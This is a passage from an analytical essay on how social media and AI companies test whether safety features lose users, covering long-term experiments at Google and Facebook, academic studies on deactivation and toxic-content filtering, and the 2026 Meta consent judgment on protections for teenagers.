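Other cases have produced less guidance. In October, Meta settled with a teenager who accused it of making Instagram and Facebook addictive. The settlement came during the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), so the jury did not decide the claim. The states' federal case against Meta instead concerned deception, unfairness and children's privacy law, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on the parties' motions. Meta's August 2026 settlement,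 by contrast, deals directly with its protections for teenagers.

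## Whether safer designs lose users over longer periods

Companies usually run a test of a week or two to judge whether a safety feature drives users away. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, give that as the typical length of a launch test, after a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Some people who use a product less at first may return later because they like it better. If most of them do, companies have rejected protections because of temporary losses. A few companies have run tests long enough to find out, and outside researchers have run experiments that measure both use and its effects on people.

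### Google's study of search advertising

Google's search advertising team wanted to know how the ads people see today change their willingness to click on ads later. The team called a learned reluctance to click on ads "ads blindness". A short A/B test mostly misses this effect, because extra ads can bring in clicks immediately, while users' habits take months to change.

Running the same test for longer does not solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The immediate effect of showing different ads is much larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to Google's software. Those shifts can hide the slow change in users' habits. The team therefore compared people who were seeing the same ads but had seen different ads in the past. It did this in two ways:

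- **A period of identical treatment afterwards.** One group saw the changed ads for months while the other saw the existing ones. Google then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining gap in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.
- **A fresh comparison group every day.** A second experiment also showed the changed ads, but to different users each day, drawn from a large pool who normally saw the existing ads. On any given day, the team could compare people who had seen the changed ads for weeks with people seeing them for one day. This let it follow the learning as it happened.

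Across 10 changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the test matters. Suppose showing fewer ads cuts revenue by 5% at once, but users eventually become 6% more likely to click on the ads that remain. If the increase after *t* days is 6% × (1 − e^(−*t*/30)), revenue changes as follows:

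| Time since the change | Increase in willingness to click | Revenue compared with the old system |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About 0% | −5% |
| Two weeks | 2.2% | −2.9% |
| Nine weeks | 5.3% | About the same |
| Three months | 5.7% | +0.4% |

A company that stopped after two weeks would reject a change that pays for itself after nine.

Google's long studies usually took about three months, too long to repeat for every launch, so the team used the results to build models that predict users' learning from metrics available in a short test. The best predictor was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on. In its conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team measured this quality by how relevant each ad was and how good a page it led to. Google then added these predictions to its overall evaluation criterion (OEC), so that a short test could account for the clicks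 Google would later lose by showing bad ads.

Google's team had few long studies to build its models from, and it found the effects of interface changes much harder to predict than those of ad changes, so a company could not assume that such a model would work for a warning or a time limit. The team also tracked browsers through cookies, which people can delete, so the results might have reflected something peculiar to people who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because ad quality predicted so reliably how much users learned.

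In response to these findings, Google changed the auction that selects ads in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on smartphones, where the long-term effects were strong, by about 50% over two years. The team described the results as good for both users and the business but published no revenue figure in its account.

Google's interests matched its users' here, because people who had learned to ignore ads brought in less money. Facebook's users seem less sensitive to ads. In a nine-year experiment, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 people and found no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of Facebook's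 ads from some of the 1,810 people in a separate experiment, and time on the platform rose by only 6%.

### Facebook's notification experiment

Facebook found a similar reversal when it sent people fewer notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post on a personal blog, quotes an account by five members of the company's analytics team. Facebook sent one group only a few notifications that it expected them to value, such as those it predicted would get the top rating in a user survey. At first, this group visited Facebook less.

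The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually visit more, and kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end of the year the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the comparison group. The team attributed this to people coming back more often on their own when they were interrupted less.

The quoted account does not include the size of the loss or the gain, or when the two groups drew level. Its authors also wanted to persuade other companies to run longer tests. But they had little reason to invent an early loss, and a two-week test would probably have shown only that loss. The blogger took the account to mean that Facebook had changed its product as a result.

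A company may be able to avoid even the early loss if it chooses notifications well. Meta (2022) described a model that estimates which notifications lead to visits that would not otherwise have happened. Instagram cut notifications substantially by sending mainly those, with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a further cut and an increase in the share of notifications that people clicked. The 2025 result is weaker evidence, because dropping the least interesting notifications raises that share even if people visit less.

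### Other long tests of feed ranking

Cunningham and colleagues collected several other cases in which a platform compared early and later results:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from a group's feed ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
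| Facebook showed a group posts in a more chronological order | Time spent down 3% after 10 days | Still falling when the test ended |

The second case resembles the earlier example of a company testing whether to remove a break reminder. The most important quality measures demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with ads, and removing these measures would have looked like an improvement in a one-month test. Unlike in the break reminder example, the harm eventually appeared in the usage metrics, because clickbait annoys the same people whose visits Facebook counts.

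Chronological feeds have not shown the same recovery. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a more chronological feed, and time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that its members still saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. A chronological feed is not necessarily safer. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the standard ranking included some quality checks.

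### Paying people to leave Facebook

In all these company tests, recovery meant that people used the product more. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) also measured how people felt. The researchers recruited 2,743 American users through Facebook ads and asked how much money each would want for deactivating their account for four weeks, ending just after the November 2018 elections. They then randomly divided the 61% who would accept less than $102, about 1,670 people, into a group paid to deactivate and a control group. More than 90% of the paid group complied.

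Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone, and they knew less about the news. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. The improvement was small, but the researchers could attribute it to leaving Facebook because they had assigned people at random. They got a far larger estimate of the harm when they compared heavier and lighter users, a method common in earlier research.

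Several weeks after the experiment, the paid group still reported using the Facebook app about 11 minutes (22%) less per day than the control group. Nine weeks after it ended, 5% still had their accounts deactivated. About 80% agreed that the break had been good for them. Some may have lost the habit, and others may have found that they enjoyed life without Facebook more than they expected.

For Facebook, this is the opposite of the notification result, because people felt better and came back less. But after four weeks away, participants still valued Facebook enough to want a fairly large payment to stay off it for another four, although the amount they asked for had dropped by up to 14%. The experiment excluded people who used Facebook for 15 minutes a day or less, and participants were younger, better educated and more left-leaning than the average user. Leaving Facebook altogether is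 a much larger change than any safety feature, so a milder limit could have different effects.

### Alternative feeds on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested milder changes for longer. They had 9,386 American adults install a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the presidential election. The researchers randomly gave each person either the platforms' usual feeds or one of five alternatives, which:

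- promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- promoted the same kinds of posts and demoted insults and outrage
- replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value
- added news from credible sources across the political spectrum

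Taken together, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. They also reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

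The result on X shows that a platform's existing ranking may not maximise use. If it doesn't, the company can adopt a better feed without doing worse on its own metric. Users typically adjust to a ranking change over about three months, so the researchers think the effects they found would probably last.

Although hostility fell, participants scored slightly worse on an index of good and bad experiences, mainly because of two of the alternatives. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened reported experiences by 0.068. A company would have to decide which result mattered more, and it could not settle this from the use metrics.

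The experiment also missed much of people's social media use because the extension worked only on desktop computers. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so it is less likely to have distorted the comparison.

### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers who removed toxic content directly found a clearer drop in use. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them for six weeks. The extension hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

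Hiding toxic posts lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, where the effect was largest, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, so a platform that hid toxic posts could lose users' time to its rivals. Participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, a benefit that a usage metric would not capture.

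People can engage more with something they would rather not see. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity had no such effect, and participants found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version.

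A much larger experiment also found that reducing toxic content lowered use, although it changed far more than toxicity. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes how an Indian video platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. Over a month, the random feed cut the number of toxic posts people viewed by 27% and the time they spent on the platform by 35%. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content cut their viewing most, and reported spending more time on other apps. Those who had seen the least were shown slightly more of it, about 13 toxic posts instead of 10. Most of the lost time may reflect the loss of personalisation, so a filter that removed only toxic posts would probably reduce use much less.

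These tests lasted four to six weeks, too short to show whether the losses would last, since YouTube's watch time took up to three months to recover. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues gives some reason to think losses might last on Facebook and Reddit, where the feed that demoted insults and outrage also appeared to reduce use.

Hiding toxic posts may not even make users feel better. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness increased. Twelve weeks after the start, their symptoms were still worse than the control group's.

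The researchers also hid a similar share of posts at random from another group, whose mental health did not change. This suggests that the effect came from hiding toxic posts in particular, rather than from hiding posts in general. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, so the filter may have cut them off from what friends were arguing about. The result is surprising and comes from a fairly small sample, and Stray and colleagues found no change in wellbeing with milder methods. The researchers do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating content, since hateful posts can lead to violence against other people. They suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look. Their result is a good reason to test how a protection affects people as well as how it affects use.

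### ChatGPT use and wellbeing

Researchers have much less experimental evidence about chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial did not test whether heavy use of ChatGPT harms people.

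According to the paper's revised abstract, none of these assigned conditions had a significant effect. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, an earlier summary from OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, described mixed effects of voice and differences between types of conversation. The revised result is a reason for more caution about those findings.

The trial could have missed small effects. If the researchers divided people equally among the three modes, each had about 327 participants. By the standard power formula, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller after adjusting for starting scores. For comparison, leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by less than half that amount.

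Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes in every condition, but this is a correlation. Such comparisons can mislead, and in the Facebook deactivation experiment they made the harm look far larger than it was.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time. People who used a chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it later, with nearly twice the odds for each step up the study's scale. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but something else, such as a break-up or an illness, could still explain both the sustained use and the lower wellbeing. If sustained use does cause the decline, a company that tracked only retention would see good results and miss the harm.

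Neither study tested whether a safer chatbot loses users. To find out, a company could randomly assign some people a time limit or a less flattering model, then track their wellbeing and use for several months. The evidence on sycophancy does not settle the question, because it mostly covers people's preferences over a few conversations or weeks.

### Which losses a longer test can reverse

A safety feature that fails a short test can pass a longer one if its benefits bring users back. People who got fewer notifications found Facebook less irritating, and people who saw less clickbait presumably found more that they wanted to read. Both groups noticed the improvement and could respond by visiting more often. A company interested only in usage would have kept both changes after a long enough test.

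Features meant to reduce use have no such mechanism. If a break reminder works by persuading people to close the app, they will still be closing it a year later, unless they have learned to ignore the reminder. A long holdout would then measure the loss more precisely and give the company a firmer reason to drop the feature. The lasting fall in use after people left Facebook suggests that some losses could continue after the feature that caused them is removed.

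Rare harms are also unlikely to affect average use. Someone ChatGPT helps through a crisis may remain a customer for years, but too few people have that experience to change the average.

Private accounts for teenagers are harder to classify. Meta's growth team forecast a lasting loss of teenage users, but Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, later hoped to gain from parents' trust. A holdout of teenagers with public accounts could measure the loss. It would largely miss the gain, because the software assigns teenagers to a group after they join, so greater trust among parents would raise sign-ups in both groups alike. The holdout would also leave its teenagers exposed to strangers for as long as the test lasted.

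## The 2026 court settlement on Meta's teen protections

In August 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, exempted several protections for teenagers from Meta's ordinary launch decisions. Four states had just begun a trial over claims that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta settled with them and most other states less than ten days later, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing.

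The judge signed the agreement on August 26 as a consent judgment, which is a settlement with the force of a court order. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the restrictions are therefore legally binding. Meta could change its own policy if a test showed that it drove users away, but it can't drop a protection in the judgment unless the court changes the order. Most of the terms last ten years.

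The judgment covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida and New Mexico did not join. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, which is why some reports put the total cost at $17 billion and others at $18 billion.

### What Meta must change

Meta has six months from August 26 to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026), so they fall due around February 26, 2027. The main ones appear in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

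| Protection | Setting for users under 18 | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined | A parent |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Pauses | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Neither announcement specifies |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Neither announcement specifies |

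Unlike TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could bypass themselves, Meta's daily limit stays in force until a parent lifts it. Meta says it will combine a teenager's time across accounts if it detects that they belong to the same person. How much the limit reduces use will depend on how many parents agree to lift it.

The pauses are probably the weakest of the four. They revive the idea behind Instagram's optional "Take a Break" reminder. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states had accused Adam Mosseri of publicly promoting that reminder despite its very limited uptake. Making the prompts a default solves the uptake problem. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* calls them "imposed breaks", but Meta describes prompts "designed to encourage intentional use". If teenagers can dismiss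 them with a tap, they may have as little effect as TikTok's did.

The settlement's rule on hiding like counts from teenagers reverses an earlier launch decision. Platformer points out that it brings back Project Daisy, an experiment that Meta declined to make the default after estimating that it would reduce advertising revenue by 1%. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, so 1% would be about $2 billion a year. The settlement will cost slightly less, an average of $1.8 billion a year, if Meta pays the full $18 billion over ten years. The size of the estimated loss helps explain Meta's earlier refusal. Hiding the counts only from teenagers should cost a small fraction of the $2 billion, which makes the new rule easier for Meta to accept.

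California calls this change a "ban" on displaying the counts, but Meta says only that teenagers won't see them by default. The difference matters if teenagers can switch the counts back on themselves.

Meta must also mute notifications during school hours and overnight, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the overnight block so teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family.

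Neither announcement mentions Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The time limits apply to Instagram and Facebook, so they apparently don't count time that a teenager spends with the chatbot in a separate app. It's less clear whether they count chats with it inside Instagram, because Meta might treat those as direct messages, which are exempt. Neither announcement lists Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters, so the suspension seems to remain a policy that Meta can end when it chooses.

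### The clauses on testing

An outsider can easily check whether Instagram locks a teenager out after two hours. Protections without a fixed number like this are harder to check. For example, Meta's software hides some posts about self-harm and stops some suspicious adults from contacting teenagers, but engineers constantly adjust both systems.

Sections II.E.2 and II.F.2 of the judgment cover protections concerning what content teenagers see and who can contact them. Meta must keep these protections at least as effective as they are now. It may run reasonable, time-limited tests of proposed safety features, but it may replace an existing feature only with one it can reasonably expect to protect teenagers at least as well.

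The clauses allow Meta to run experiments but restrict what it may conclude from them. A court order to leave the software unchanged would have stopped Meta from improving it, and adults who want to reach children learn how to get around a fixed filter.

Suppose Instagram blocks messages to teenagers from adults whom its software considers suspicious. A team proposes delivering the messages with a warning instead, so that teenagers can decide whether to reply. It tests the idea on 200,000 teenagers and keeps the block for another 200,000. The results, which are invented, look like this:

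| Teenagers per 200,000 who | With the block | With the warning | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Instagram each day | 120,000 | 121,200 | +1,200 | about 310 |
| Report a sexual approach by an adult | 200 | 220 | +20 | about 20 |

Under an ordinary launch rule, the warning ships, because use has clearly risen and the rise in reports is not statistically significant.

Under the judgment, the gain in use does not justify replacing the block with the warning. Meta has to ask whether it can reasonably expect the warning to protect teenagers as well as the block does, and the test gives it little reason to think so. The best estimate is a 10% rise in reports of sexual approaches, though the data are compatible with anything from a 10% fall to a 30% rise. Unless Meta had other evidence in the warning's favour, it would have to keep the block or design something better.

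This is close to a non-inferiority test, but the clauses use a standard of reasonableness instead of a statistical margin. Meta's lawyers could argue that even a small test with no significant increase in harm gives the company a reasonable expectation. The auditor, and ultimately the judge, would decide whether to accept that argument.

Meta could get a clearer answer from a larger test. By the standard formula, it would need about 1.6 million teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in these reports. Instagram has enough teenagers for that, but the test would expose 1.6 million of them to the weaker protection. A short, small test would put fewer at risk but leave Meta unsure whether reports had risen. This tradeoff remains even though the judgment lets the auditor inspect a test's length and whether it was reasonable.

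The clauses handle gradual erosion better than most launch rules because the judgment compares each later version of a protection with its present level rather than with the version just before it. But that comparison will be possible in 2030 only if someone measures the present level now and keeps measuring in the same way. Meta has said it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences.

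### The auditor's powers and their limits

The choice of metric can decide the outcome of such a comparison. In the example, a warning might make teenagers more aware of the reporting button, so that reports rise even if adults don't approach them more often. Counting the teenagers who replied to an adult whom Meta later banned might give a different result. The judgment lets an independent auditor set or approve the metrics used to judge Meta's compliance. This is a change from the earlier cases, in which the company chose how to measure its own protections.

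The settlement already sets one metric, requiring Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An auditor can check response times from a log, but would also need to check a sample of the decisions, because Meta could meet the target by closing reports carelessly.

MLex calls the auditor the "key enforcement pillar" of the settlement and reports that they will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general. California says the auditor will have extensive access to information and can take concerns to the states. That access gives someone outside Meta a view of the experiments behind its decisions. Such experiments previously became public mainly through leaks and lawsuits.

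The auditor's recommendations are not binding. If Meta rejected one, the states would presumably have to persuade the judge that Meta had broken the order. The auditor's reports are also confidential, so parents and researchers will not be able to read them. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that the audits last five years. Most of the protections last ten, so the states will have to find violations without the auditor's help during the second half of that period.

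Meta had resisted closer supervision a few months earlier. In May 2026, one of its compliance executives testified in New Mexico's separate case that a court-ordered monitor would slow work on new child-safety features, according to *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026). New Mexico did not get an auditor in its court order, though the other states did. The executive's warning had some basis, since extra reviews take time. But Meta agreed to an auditor in August, which suggests that it can develop safety features under some outside oversight, at least when the overseer only makes recommendations.

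The day after the settlement, Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, said he could see no monitoring of Meta's internal data and no real disclosure of harm (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). He stressed that this was an early reaction after an hour with the document. The auditor's access to information answers part of his objection, but his concern about disclosure still stands because what the auditor learns stays confidential.

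Platformer reports that Meta agreed to an independent foundation through which researchers will get data from users who consent. The data may not represent all users, and teenagers in the most trouble may be among the least likely to consent. Researchers could still use it to study effects that Meta has no commercial reason to report.

### Limits and payments that depend on TikTok and YouTube

Some terms take effect only if Meta's rivals accept similar ones. If they do, the daily limit on Instagram and Facebook drops from two hours to one, and the overnight block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

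The difference between a one-hour and a two-hour limit is large. Teenagers on TikTok averaged 108.5 minutes a day before the company tested its prompt. If use of Meta's apps is similar, a teenager with average use would stay under the two-hour limit but lose more than 40 minutes a day under the one-hour limit.

About 30% of the money is conditional too. By Meta's account, the states will receive about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever happens. Meta will release the other $5.3 billion only if two things happen:

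1. YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and measures to check users' ages.
2. Each of them pays an amount matching the $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's.

If both companies paid in full, the states would collect nearly $16 billion more, including Meta's share, so they have a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Meta would also pay more if its rivals joined, but it would benefit because teenagers who reached the limit on Instagram could no longer switch to TikTok for the rest of the evening.

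Meta planned to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. At an interest rate of 5%, the unconditional $12.7 billion, paid in equal yearly instalments, is worth about $10 billion today. Meta may have calculated the expense differently, but the figure is consistent with Meta not yet expecting to pay the conditional part.

Meta defends the conditions by arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta has an interest in making this argument, but some evidence supports it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent more time on other websites.

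Suppose a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram reaches the two-hour limit and moves 40 of the remaining 60 minutes to TikTok. Meta's launch review would record the loss of a full hour of use, but the teenager's total use would fall by only 20 minutes, a third of what the designers hoped for. TikTok's reviewers would face the same calculation if they considered a limit. Each company then has a reason to wait for the other, even if both would accept a limit that applied to everyone.

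The settlement deals with this problem by making stricter limits conditional on other platforms adopting the same ones. Its weakness is that Instagram's users have to wait for the stricter limits until other platforms agree. If a one-hour limit is safer for a 14-year-old, it is presumably safer whether or not YouTube has one. Meta's argument is also weaker for the overnight block than for the daily limit, since some teenagers who lose access to Instagram at 10 p.m. will go to sleep rather than open another app.

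Others see the conditions as a way to hurt Meta's competitors. An analysis in Fortune (2026) described the settlement as a 1% tax on Meta and "a play to box in TikTok and YouTube". The 1% figure is about right, because $1.8 billion a year is 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Lawrence called the deal a "Trojan horse" that Meta could use to steer future regulation towards industry self-regulation. He also feared that it would create barriers for new social networks that don't depend on engagement. A start-up would find it much harder than Meta to pay for age checks and audits. But the announced conditions name only TikTok and YouTube, so the risk to start-ups depends on whether lawmakers later apply the same rules to everyone.

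### What the judgment leaves to Meta's own metrics

The judgment restricts how long teenagers can scroll but does much less to regulate how Meta chooses the posts they see. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations and turn off autoplay, and a parent can require either setting. If neither a teenager nor a parent changes the feed setting, the personalised feed stays on, and Meta can continue to improve it by testing which version people use most.

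The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers this the main failing. It credits the settlement with making time limits a default, but objects that Meta only has to remind teenagers of the other feed four times a year. Meta has offered a chronological feed in the European Union for years because of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The institute says there is no measurable evidence that this has made young people more satisfied or improved their wellbeing.

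Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few people change their default settings and that the chronological feed option covers only the home feed. She also thought a chronological feed was a poor alternative and would have preferred to let users choose which subjects and people shape their recommendations. The low uptake of Instagram's optional tools supports her point about defaults. It is harder to say whether the chronological feed should be the default, because in Meta's 2020 experiment it reduced use but also showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

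Two other critics made the same objection more broadly. Meetali Jain, who runs the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Hendrix that the settlement doesn't disrupt personalisation, which she called the main driver of Meta's business model. Katharina Kopp argued in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so when its design captures that attention, the business is "working as intended".

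A company with that incentive may look for ways to make up for the lost time. Meta's engineers could try to fit more advertising into a teenager's two hours, or encourage more use of the features that the limit doesn't count. But the daily limit caps what they can gain from a more compelling feed, because better recommendations can't add scrolling time once a teenager has used up the two hours. If a teenager would stop sooner, Meta has the same reason as before to keep them watching.

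### Objections from New Mexico and from defenders of free speech

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, had already won a jury verdict and a court order against Meta. He said the multistate settlement fell short of what his state had secured, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Torrez has a reason to stress the value of his own victory, and the settlement includes an auditor, which New Mexico's order lacks. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, dismissed the payment as "peanuts".

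Child-safety groups had mixed reactions. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that the deal included many of the protections her group had sought, but she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could learn what Meta knew and when. The settlement spared Mark Zuckerberg from testifying. Evidence about how Meta weighed safety against growth would have helped other regulators judge the company's future decisions, so the loss is serious. But a verdict would have taken months, an appeal could have taken years, and the states might have lost.

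Civil liberties lawyers worry that the protections go too far. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought some of them, including limits on notifications at night and during school, were reasonable on their own, but she was concerned about the age checks. To find teenagers who claim to be adults, Meta will have to collect more data about all its users. This is hard to avoid, because a large share of Instagram's teenagers had registered as adults and would otherwise get none of the judgment's protections. Ruane also feared that governments could use the restrictions on sexual content to censor material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

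An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that the states used the settlement to get around the First Amendment's free speech protections, and that states should not use agreements to obtain restrictions they can't impose by law. In 2025, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law with a similar rule on like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health.

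Ruane told Jackson that the constitutional question is largely closed for this settlement because Meta consented to it. It isn't clear that users who dislike the new limits can challenge them. The ruling on like counts still matters for other companies. If it stands, California can't pass a law requiring TikTok to hide like counts and would need TikTok's agreement, which states can get only from a company that has reason to fear a trial.

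Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, took a calmer view in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), observing that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. Specialists quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought many of the terms could help limit use and unhealthy comparison with others, but that regulation might still be necessary. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, in *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, were less hopeful that the deal alone would create real change.

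Meta presents the agreement as a continuation of its earlier work with parents and experts, and as a "new industry standard". It published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. It also wants laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers, which would move some of the burden to Apple and Google.

### Compliance so far

The product changes are not due until early December 2026, more than two months away, so compliance is mostly untested. The fixed terms will be the easiest to check, since any parent can see whether Instagram locks at midnight. People outside Meta, the auditor and the states will find it harder to tell whether the content and contact protections remain as effective as they were in August.

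Learning whether the changes help teenagers will be even harder. Meta will apply them to everyone under 18 in the participating states, which leaves no control group there. Florida may offer a rough comparison if Meta keeps the old settings there. Researchers could track sleep, wellbeing and total screen time among teenagers in Florida and neighbouring Georgia before and after the change. However, a new state law or school phone ban in either state could distort the result.

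## Launch rules written by AI companies and by law

The Meta judgment applies only to Meta and barely addresses chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own rules that touch on engagement, and laws in California and the European Union cover some AI products. A written rule best protects a safety feature when it specifies, before anyone sees test results, how much harm is too much and who can make exceptions. Most of the companies' rules leave at least one of these points undecided.

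### OpenAI's pledges about time spent

Three days before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it added. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing.

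OpenAI thus played down session length as a metric but kept return rate. Its statement gives a reviewer no reason to object to a break reminder that only shortens sessions, but the reviewer could fairly object if the reminder also lowers the share of people who return each day, as the hypothetical reminder did. The statement contains no non-inferiority margin, because OpenAI did not say how large a fall in return rate it would accept to keep a protection.

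The same post introduced ChatGPT's break reminders. Its example shows a small window with the question "is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural, which would still allow it to make them much rarer after a disappointing test.

OpenAI made a firmer pledge in January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertising. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," it wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It planned to show the first ads beneath answers, to American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the pledge about time spent the hardest of OpenAI's advertising promises to keep.

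The doubt is reasonable because ads change OpenAI's incentives. Every answer costs OpenAI money to compute, so a company funded by subscriptions gains little from longer conversations. Once ads appear beneath answers, each extra answer is another place to sell an ad. OpenAI limited this incentive where it would do the most damage, by keeping ads out of conversations about mental health and off accounts it believes belong to minors. But the pledge covers only time spent, so it still allows goals such as the 5% rise in daily active users.

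### Engagement in the Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, is more precise because it ranks its instructions by authority. Developers and users can override many of them, but not the "root" rules at the top. In autumn 2025, OpenAI added two root sections that relate to engagement, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

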